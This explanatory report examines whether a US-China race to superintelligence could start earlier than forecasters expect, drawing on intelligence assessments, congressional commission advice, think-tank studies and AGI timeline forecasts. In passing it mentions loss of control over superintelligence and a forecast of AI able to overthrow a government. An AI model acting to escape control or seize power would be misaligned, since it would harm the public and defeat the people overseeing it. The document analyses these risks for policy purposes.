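# Could a US-China race to superintelligence start earlier than think tanks and government forecasters expect?

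## What would count as the start of a race to superintelligence?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and many people in American politics and business say the two countries are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Nobody has built such a system yet, and people disagree about whether the two governments are racing to build one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how the idea that a race is already under way has taken hold in the United States, but they think it "far from clear" that the idea is true.

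The disagreement is partly over facts, such as what the Chinese government is spending and why, and partly over what counts as the start of a race. Two people could agree on the facts, yet one who watches the AI companies will say that the race started years ago, while one who is waiting for a new Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, will say that it hasn't started. So the claim that a race may start earlier than forecasters expect is neither right nor wrong until someone defines the start.

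The date a race starts is also different from the date superintelligence arrives and the date governments come to believe it is near. Governments act on what they believe, so a race could start long before the technology exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that a race may begin before such systems are imminent. But Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. If they are right, the technology could be close before either government acts. A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is therefore weak evidence about when a race will start, unless it also covers what governments will notice and when.

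### AGI and superintelligence

Many forecasts concern an earlier milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), researchers still have no clear way to measure how close AGI is.

Definitions of AGI also differ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as AI at roughly the level of the median human, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition is much more demanding, requiring a system to be no worse than the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several more definitions, including one common in expert surveys (AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human) and others based on economic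 effects rather than ability. A system could surpass the median human and still fall well short of the best mathematician, lawyer and engineer, so two forecasters who expect exactly the same technical progress could publish AGI dates years apart.

Even a precise definition of AGI may not settle when it arrives. *A Definition of AGI* divides human cognition into ten domains and adapts psychological tests to score AI systems on each. In October 2025 it put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the totals are out of date, but the pattern of scores is still useful. The models did well on tasks where knowledge was enough and very badly at storing long-term memories. With abilities this uneven, AI might reach human level in some domains before others, and governments could argue for a long time about whether AGI had arrived.

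The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo people at every intellectual activity, and reasoned that it would be the last invention humans ever needed to make. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses that word for much the same concept. *From AGI to ASI* reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks that matter to people, which excludes a program that is superhuman only at chess. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap between such a system and humans could be like the one between humans and frogs or fieldmice.

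### Why a government would want to be first

The argument for getting superintelligence first depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better AI writes better algorithms, designs better chips and helps to make more of them, and each of these improves AI further. Without this feedback, a country could accept getting superintelligence second, even if it were very useful. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, since AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering.

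The prize at the end is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, lay out the reasoning that leads from the explosion to the prize. They call it the "dominance doctrine", and it is one of three schools of thought in their survey. It goes like this:

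1. AI systems take over most or all of the work of AI research. The abilities of human experts no longer limit the pace, and AI may loosen other limits too, for instance by designing faster chips.
2. Whoever has the best AI now improves fastest, so the gap between leader and follower can only widen. Even a small lead at this point becomes impossible to close.
3. The leader turns the same systems to military technology. The possibilities include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and huge coordinated swarms of drones.
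4. The leader can then neutralise its rivals at little cost to itself, stop their AI programmes by threat or by force, and keep its position for good.

This argument assumes that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it. Another of the three schools disagrees and expects the winner to lose control along with everyone else. But a government that accepts the four steps will believe that even a small lead matters enormously. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is the best-known statement of this view, as saying that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

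Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the temptation to race as a prisoner's dilemma between two governments, each of which either races or holds back. On the scores that supporters of racing have in mind, a government gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Only the order of the numbers matters. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both governments race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back.

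The two philosophers think that these scores are wrong. They cut the score for mutual racing to 1, because haste makes catastrophe more likely, and the score for racing alone to 3, because a lead might not bring domination after all. Against a rival that holds back, racing now gains nothing. Against a rival that races, it still beats holding back by 1 to 0, and the authors decline to say what a government should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what. (They think no government could be certain of that.)

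The choice of scores affects when a race would begin. Under the original scores, a government has reason to start racing as soon as it believes the prize is real, but under the revised scores it has reason to wait until it believes the other side is racing. A mistaken belief that the other side is racing would have the same effect as a true one.

### Is there a finish line?

Some writers think "race" is the wrong word. In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* (Lowy Institute, January 2026), Sam Roggeveen says the metaphor suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, and perhaps a decisive edge for the winner. He doubts that AI development has to have any of these.

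Roggeveen relies on Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology. Wang judges that China is behind the United States in AI, though not by years, and that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence. The United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and Wang sees no obvious reason why it would keep a monopoly on superintelligence, unless the advantage were immediately decisive. He wants America to win "the AI future", a much broader contest with no finish line, which includes building power plants, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and their workers to use the technology.

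Roggeveen points out that the race for the bomb mattered in the Second World War, which would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. On this view, whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a weapon that surpasses even nuclear arms, and on whether the United States and China are struggling for survival or competing for advantage over the long term.

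Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree with much of this. They accept that a race must have a defined goal, and say that there is no such thing as a GDP race. The only goal they can find for this race is a decisive strategic advantage, which they doubt is within reach. If AI improves through a long series of levels, a country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The follower could also stay close by stealing the leading model or sabotaging the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a determined government could manage the theft, because they place AI companies at about two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers.

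A government can race for a prize that turns out not to exist. A race starts when the people who control budgets and armies believe that there is a finish line and that the other side might cross it. Wang's argument gives those people a good reason not to race, and it might persuade them. If it doesn't, it is little help in predicting what they will do.

### Three kinds of race

Much of the confusion about whether a race has begun comes from using "race" for three different situations. In a company race, AI firms compete to build the most capable system, regardless of what governments do. In a one-sided race, one government commits national resources to reaching superintelligence first while the other does not. In a two-sided race, both governments knowingly make that commitment. In this report, "the race" on its own means the two-sided race.

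The race between companies has begun by any definition. By September 2025, Amadori and colleagues had reported a marked increase in the number of efforts aimed explicitly at superintelligence, including those of OpenAI, Meta, the start-up Safe Superintelligence and the Chinese firm Alibaba. But companies also compete for customers and investors, and they would compete even if neither government had any interest in the outcome.

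The test is stricter for governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say an actor is racing if its decisions about advanced AI are motivated primarily by the goal of developing it faster than others. Such an actor avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. A government that spends heavily on AI to improve hospitals or grow its economy is not racing by this definition.

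| Kind of race | What has to be true | Has it begun? (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Company race | AI firms compete to build the most capable system | Yes; several firms had declared superintelligence as their aim by September 2025 |
| One-sided race | One government commits national resources to reaching superintelligence first, and the other does not | Depends on the evidence about each government |
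| Two-sided race | Both governments knowingly commit national resources to reaching it before the other | Depends on the evidence about both governments, and on what each knows of the other |

A race that only one government is running matters because it could lead to a two-sided one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a government that races because it believes its rival is bound to race may bring about the race it fears. This pattern is close to what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened, so both arm.

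### How to recognise a government that is racing

When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that the world was not in a race to AGI, they pointed to what was missing. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems. Talented people still moved between laboratories and between countries. And many leading models were open-weight, which means that anyone may download and run them. Rendall and colleagues, in October 2026, added that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race had not yet appeared at anything like the same level. Turned round, these absences suggest what to look for. Four signs would count as evidence that a government is racing:

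1. It states a goal of reaching superintelligence first.
2. It directs public money to that goal, or compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI).
3. It takes control of the leading laboratories or puts their work under secrecy.
4. It decides to move faster because of the rival's progress.

A stated goal is the easiest of these to find and the least reliable, since people can state a goal without acting on it, and those who state it often don't make the decisions. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission advises Congress but doesn't set policy, and its recommendation concerned AGI rather than superintelligence.

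Spending is better evidence, if we can tell what it pays for. A new public data centre might be used to train a superintelligence or to forecast the weather. State control and secrecy are also ambiguous, because a government might guard a laboratory only to keep out thieves and terrorists, without trying to speed up its work. Open-weight releases are weaker evidence against a race than they seem, because a government could let companies release last year's model while keeping this year's secret.

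A decision to speed up because of the rival comes closest to what racing means. It is also the hardest to observe, because officials seldom publish their real reasons, and politicians who want fewer rules for other reasons can cite China as a justification. The most convincing case would be a government that learns of a rival's advance, soon afterwards funds a larger effort or drops a safety rule, and gives the advance as its reason.

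Secrecy also makes the start of a race harder to date, because it hides the other signs. A government that made its laboratories' work secret would probably conceal the budget and the goal as well. Outsiders who waited for all four signs to become public would then date the start too late, perhaps by years.

The word "superintelligence" has also become ambiguous in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the technology and the legal definition have not changed. The definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, which would include an email spam filter.

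Federal agencies' use of "super intelligence" can mislead anyone who searches official documents for signs of a race. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that calls Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. A Super Intelligence Task Force under the director of national intelligence has recently produced guidance on compliance, among other things. Before September 2026, an American official's announcement of a programme to lead the world in super intelligence would have been the clearest example of the first sign, but today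 it could refer to ordinary AI software.

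## What have think tanks and government forecasters expected?

Official forecasts of when a US-China race to superintelligence might start are hard to find. In the assessments and reports described below, no government body or think tank names a year for the start of a two-sided race or gives its own date for superintelligence. The closest is the view of a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who thought superintelligence unlikely to appear in 2026. Dates for advanced AI come mostly from surveys of experts and from individual forecasters.

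Think tanks and government forecasters have still published a good deal about AI and China. Some of their reports treat a race as under way, and one official commission has asked Congress to start one.

### The intelligence agencies

The best-known official forecast in the United States is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the law requires the intelligence agencies to produce each year. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) says it focuses on the most serious threats "primarily during the next year".

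The agencies devote about one page of more than thirty to AI. They call it "a defining technology for the 21st century" and put it, along with quantum computing, at the centre of a contest for technological leadership. They write that leading in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that armies have used AI in recent conflicts to help choose targets. They consider China the most capable competitor and say it aims to replace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030.

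The chapter on technology and the pages on China don't mention AGI or superintelligence. ODNI (2026), the office of the director of national intelligence, doesn't mention them either in the opening statement it prepared for the Senate hearing on the assessment. The statement comes closest when it warns of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people", but it doesn't say what kind of machines these would be or when anyone might build them.

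American analysts describe 2030 as China's target date for leading the world in AI, but they don't predict that China will meet it. The goal is leadership in AI generally, which China could achieve by selling the most widely used models and putting them into the most factories, without trying to build a superintelligence.

Earlier editions gave AI less space. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three. In 2024 the agencies wrote that AI was "moving into its industrial age" and listed specific dangers, such as new chemical weapons, faked content and the surveillance of dissidents. In 2025 they described a Chinese national strategy to become the "most influential AI power by 2030" and discussed Russia's use of AI against drones. By 2026 AI was a theme throughout the document. The agencies came to see AI as more important over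 those two years, but the only date they gave for China's ambitions, 2030, did not change.

In the 2026 assessment, the agencies write that America's lead in AI, including chip design, is driving other powers to build competitive AI industries. They describe this kind of reaction much more explicitly for space, where they expect improvements to American satellites to "pose a security dilemma to U.S. competitors" and probably to push those competitors towards new weapons. They also think Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, will make the United States more willing to use force. The technology chapter does not consider how China would respond if the United States set out to build superintelligence first.

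That gap may exist only in public documents, because the assessment is the unclassified version of the agencies' views. In its foreword, the agencies offer policymakers more information in a classified setting, so an official forecast of a race could exist without outsiders knowing.

### Scenarios for 2030 and 2040

The US National Intelligence Council, which helps prepare the threat assessments, looked further ahead in *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The report contains five scenarios for the world in 2040. In one, "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China trade heavily with each other while competing for technological dominance. The scenarios differ mainly in how well countries cooperate and which powers lead, and none depends on who gets superintelligence first.

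In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science drew up five scenarios for AI in 2030. In one, a large laboratory launches a service that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In another, called "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and the technology falls short of people's hopes. The office was describing futures that ministers should be ready for, and didn't say which was most likely.

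A scenario of this kind is a weak baseline because the British government could say it had considered the possibility whether a laboratory released an AGI in 2030 or AI disappointed everyone. The dates in the titles are the years in which the scenarios are set, and *Global Trends 2040* does not predict that anything in particular will wait until 2040.

### The commission that asked for a race

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security, took a much clearer position. In November 2024, it called for a Manhattan Project-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

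The Commission also used a very demanding definition of AGI. It meant systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This is close to what most writers call superintelligence, so the proposal was nearer to a race for superintelligence than the term "AGI" suggests.

The Commission made this proposal without forecasting when AGI would arrive or showing that China was close. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck", but that judgement covered a range of important technologies, with each country ahead in some of them.

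A year later the Commission's emphasis had changed. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The Commission marked ten of that year's recommendations as key, and none of the nine whose text appears on USCC's *Recommendations* page repeats the call for an AGI programme. The nine cover subjects including medicines, biotechnology, the power grid, space, online scams and Taiwan. One would stop American firms from selling certain advanced chips to Chinese customers but let those customers rent access to them through the cloud.

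One of the nine describes a race, but in quantum computing. The Commission wanted a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. It presumed that China "is actively racing" to build quantum computers able to break encryption, and that China is probably hiding where its most advanced work takes place and how far it has got. The Commission publicly named the technology, the rival and a deadline, but it has published nothing so specific about superintelligence.

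The tenth key recommendation is classified. The public text says only that it relates to competition between the United States and China in advanced technology. It might concern AGI, quantum computing, or something else, so outsiders can't be sure that the Commission dropped its idea from 2024.

USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026) included the 2024 definition of AGI in a short list of key AI concepts, but its main argument is about China's use of open AI models in industry. It argues that China could build an advantage in AI even if American controls kept it from training the most powerful systems, because open models need less computing power to run and Chinese factories that use them produce industrial data nobody else has. On this view, the United States could win a race to superintelligence and still fall behind in manufacturing.

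The same interest in industry and supply chains runs through USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November. Its two chapters on technology deal with China's use of data and with its bid to control AI "from wafer to weights", that is, from the chips to the finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, describes the main proposals among its 30 recommendations:

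- Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited licence before Americans could use them for certain purposes, such as running critical infrastructure.
- Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.
- Data brokers could not transfer sensitive personal data to people under the jurisdiction of China or other foreign adversaries, even with the consent of the person concerned.

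The summary lists no programme to build AGI. These proposals would protect American data and chip supplies and limit the use of Chinese models, however frontier AI develops. In two years, the Commission's leading public advice on AI changed from reaching AGI first to managing the risks of Chinese technology.

### Think tanks

Think tanks have more freedom to speculate, and several have taken AGI seriously without saying when to expect it. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon, treat AGI as plausible and its timing as deeply uncertain in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The five problems are sudden "wonder weapons", broad shifts in power between countries, amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability.

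The problem of instability is the most relevant to the start of a race. Mitre and Predd argue that the pursuit of AGI could raise tensions and even lead to conflict, whether or not anyone succeeds in building it. If they are right, planners have to prepare for a race before they know whether the technology will work, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive wouldn't help them much.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that specialises in defence, looked at the rivalry itself in August 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) defines AGI loosely, as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. It explicitly declines to judge whether or when AGI will emerge. The analysis starts from a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what the two governments would do, using what it calls "informed speculation". It divides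 the competition into four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of it.
3. One state has AGI and the other doesn't.
4. Both states have it.

The phases come in order but have no dates. They may also be hard to tell apart, since CNAS warns that AGI might not emerge at a single observable moment. If so, a government might not know which phase it was in, and might wrongly believe its rival was about to reach AGI.

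Even the opening phase may not have begun. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim of China's AI community, "at least not yet", and may never be. Two governments could also pursue AGI without racing to get it first.

CNAS also doubts that the winner of a race to AGI would automatically dominate. The winner would still have to turn AGI into wealth, military power or influence, and AGI would have to do useful jobs at a lower cost than the alternatives, which CNAS says could sometimes prove unworkable. This weakens the case that winning would bring a decisive strategic advantage, which is the main reason for racing.

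Although CNAS considers a race uncertain and doesn't date it, some of its advice would suit a government that expected one. It wants Washington to track the inputs to AGI and to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first, and calls for diplomatic channels with China on AI.

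The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, published predictions for 2026 by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They disagree with one another on most of the points relevant here. Chris McGuire thought the world could be entering an "AI takeoff", in which capabilities advance fast enough to transform economies and national security. He expected competition to intensify in 2026 "as both sides race" for the advantages of AI that can design, code and reason better than humans. McGuire treated the race as already under way, at least if "sides" includes companies as well as governments, which he doesn't make clear.

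Michael Horowitz wrote in the same collection that superintelligence was unlikely in 2026. He compared AI to electricity and thought the year's most important trend would be its adoption by businesses, consumers and governments. Jessica Brandt rejected the idea of a single AI race and described several overlapping contests, including one at the frontier, one to put AI into national security systems, and one to shape international norms. All three contributors wrote for the Council about the same year and took different views, so it makes little sense to say that the Council itself expects an early race or a late one.

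Specialists on China have tended to doubt that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming to achieve AGI. The research firm Rhodium Group made a related criticism of American strategy in August, warning in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* against a fixation on whatever makes the United States the leader today, because China will compete using its own strengths as the technology changes.

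By December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, had put "recursive self-improvement" (AI improving itself, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion) at the centre of the debate over American controls on technology for China. Goujon and Reynolds describe a choice between striking deals with Beijing and strictly enforcing limits on chips and compute, and think a middle path is more likely than either. Advice on trade policy now includes an idea once discussed mainly by people who write about superintelligence. But the paper is about export controls, and we can't infer from a dispute over those when the two governments will start racing.

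### Do these bodies expect a late race?

| Body | Date | What it forecast or proposed | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council | 2021 | Five scenarios, none built around superintelligence | 2040 |
| UK Government Office for Science | 2023 | Five scenarios, including a plausible claim of AGI and one in which AI disappoints | 2030 |
| US intelligence agencies, as Defense One reports | 2024 | Governments likely to use generative AI to repress critics abroad | "Next several years" |
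| USCC | November 2024 | Proposed a programme to race to AGI | None given |
| RAND (Mitre and Predd) | 2025 | AGI plausible; its pursuit could cause instability | None given |
| US intelligence agencies, as Defense One reports | 2025 | China aims to be the most influential AI power | 2030, for China's goal |
| USCC | November 2025 | No AGI programme among its public key recommendations; a race in quantum computing | 2030, for quantum |
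| McGuire and colleagues | Undated | Split: possible "takeoff" and a race; superintelligence unlikely; "race" the wrong word | 2026 |
| U.S. Intelligence Community | March 2026 | AI a defining technology; China aims to lead | Mainly the next year; 2030 for China's goal |
| CNAS | August 2026 | Four phases of competition over AGI | Declines to date AGI |
| USCC | November 2026 | Chapters on China's use of data and its bid to control the AI supply chain | None given for AGI |
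| Rhodium Group | December 2026 | A middle path on technology controls more likely than either extreme | None given for a race |

Very little in the table supports the question's assumption that forecasters expect a race to start late. McGuire expected both sides to be racing in 2026, so a race that began tomorrow would be no earlier than he expected. The Commission wanted the United States to start one in 2024. RAND and CNAS give no date, so a race can't be shown to start earlier than they expect.

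The sceptics are the only people a race would clearly surprise. If Brandt is right that "race" is the wrong metaphor, a two-sided race shouldn't happen at all, so one would contradict her whether it began next month or in 2035. Chan's testimony describes only what Chinese policymakers wanted in April 2026, so he could still be right if they later changed their minds.

The intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment mainly covers the period up to spring 2027, and its public chapter on technology contains no warning of a race to superintelligence. If a race began before then, the agencies would have failed to warn of it in the public document meant for such warnings, but that wouldn't show they had predicted a later date.

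A race could also begin before governments have prepared for it. The Commission's recent advice on AI is about supply chains, data and the safety of Chinese models. This advice may be sensible, but little of it would help a president decide what to do on learning that China had started a crash programme. The claim that a race might come "earlier than expected" is most defensible if it means "before governments are prepared", because there are almost no published forecasts to compare it with.

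### Why official assessments stay close to the present

The simplest reason is that the agencies' task is to warn about the coming year. But they do look further ahead when they have something to count. They project that missiles able to threaten the American homeland will increase from more than 3,000 today to more than 16,000 by 2035. Intelligence agencies are used to watching the factories and test flights that missile programmes involve, and an analyst can extend the trend.

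The agencies will also judge a rival's timetable if the question is clear enough. In the same assessment, they conclude that Chinese leaders don't currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. They haven't published a similar judgment on whether Chinese leaders currently plan to build superintelligence before the United States does.

The agencies do write about quantum computers that could break today's encryption, although nobody has built one. They list the engineering problems that remain and call the timeframe unclear. They could have written about AGI in the same way, so a shortage of hard evidence can't fully explain why they didn't. One likely reason is that AGI has no agreed definition on which to base a warning, whereas everyone agrees on what it would mean for a quantum computer to break a code.

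Politics also affects what the assessment covers. ODNI told the Senate that the 2026 edition follows the order of priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy, beginning with threats to the homeland. Defense One notes that it barely mentions AI-generated disinformation, which was prominent in 2024 and has since spread widely. A subject can drop out of the assessment while the threat is growing, so its absence doesn't show that analysts think it unimportant.

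Outside critics don't necessarily push the agencies to look further ahead. An April review in The National Interest (2026), a foreign-policy magazine, praised much of the assessment but criticised it for hedging on the most pressing threats, including cyber operations already in progress, the most likely form of a crisis over Taiwan, and the situation in Europe. Such criticism gives an agency little reason to devote its few pages to a technology that may be years away.

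These assessments are also of limited use for predicting a race because they cover threats to the United States, mostly from abroad, and the agencies don't publish forecasts of what their own president will do. An American decision could start a race, and the agencies might not foresee it even if they judged China's intentions perfectly.

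## How soon could superintelligence come, and how long before it would a race begin?

Official bodies give almost no dates for superintelligence. Other forecasts made in 2026 ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century, and in November several well-known forecasters moved their dates much earlier. A government doesn't have to accept the earliest dates to decide to race. Someone who thinks superintelligence is probably twenty years away can still see a real chance of it within five, and five years isn't long to build power plants, data centres and a secure laboratory before a rival does.

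### Forecasts and their milestones

The most cautious recent forecasts come from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel between 20 April and 11 May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked about a demanding kind of AGI: a system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

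The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates exclude the 20% chance that the century ends without AGI. Including it moves the experts' 50% date from 2050 to roughly 2057.

The panel also expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on the same measure.

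Forecasters who published in November had seen another six months of progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, describes a change of mind over three months. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027.

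Others are less sure. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a debate between researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but he also sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. By Patel's account, the two agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that society needs a plan in either case.

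Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group forecasts a narrower milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the milestone to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

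| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
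| Daniel Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts are for different milestones. A machine that does AI research better than anyone might still be a poor lawyer, or too expensive to replace one. The rest comes from disagreement about how quickly automated research would produce AI that is better at everything. The milestone in the last row of the table could come only a little before the one in the first row if that happens quickly, or decades before it if the feedback from automated research is weak.

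In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz objects to treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline, but thinks it is clearly a mistake to give it no meaningful chance. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year.

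These short forecasts have reached people who work in defence. On 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of Defense One that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. "As soon as" gives the early end of a range, so the median could be years later, though an official deciding whether to race might still care about the early end.

### AI that speeds up AI research

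Much of the movement in November followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

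Other figures are consistent with this. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that by August Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. But spending measures how much researchers use the agents, and their discoveries may not have increased in proportion.

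Doubling the pace of progress is harder than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must already be working many times faster. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study. The argument goes like this:

1. AI capability grows because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. (If each had supplied half of the growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast.) Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
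2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. So researchers would need to do between four and nine times as much work.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months of this, researchers need a larger boost just to keep up the new pace, perhaps ten times their old output.

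Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's answer. Cotra compares a boost of that size to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. If better models speed up the researchers further, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The same steps also support a more cautious reading. If ten times the research effort has only doubled progress, doubling it again will take another very large increase in effort, which AI may not provide. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but most of the forecasts cover much longer periods.

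Patel expects the boost to continue because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. By autumn 2026 an OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions, as opposed to proving things. Patel replies that AI research needs such questions less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want understanding, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training method produces a better model, which it can test by experiment. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields would help a great deal with that work.

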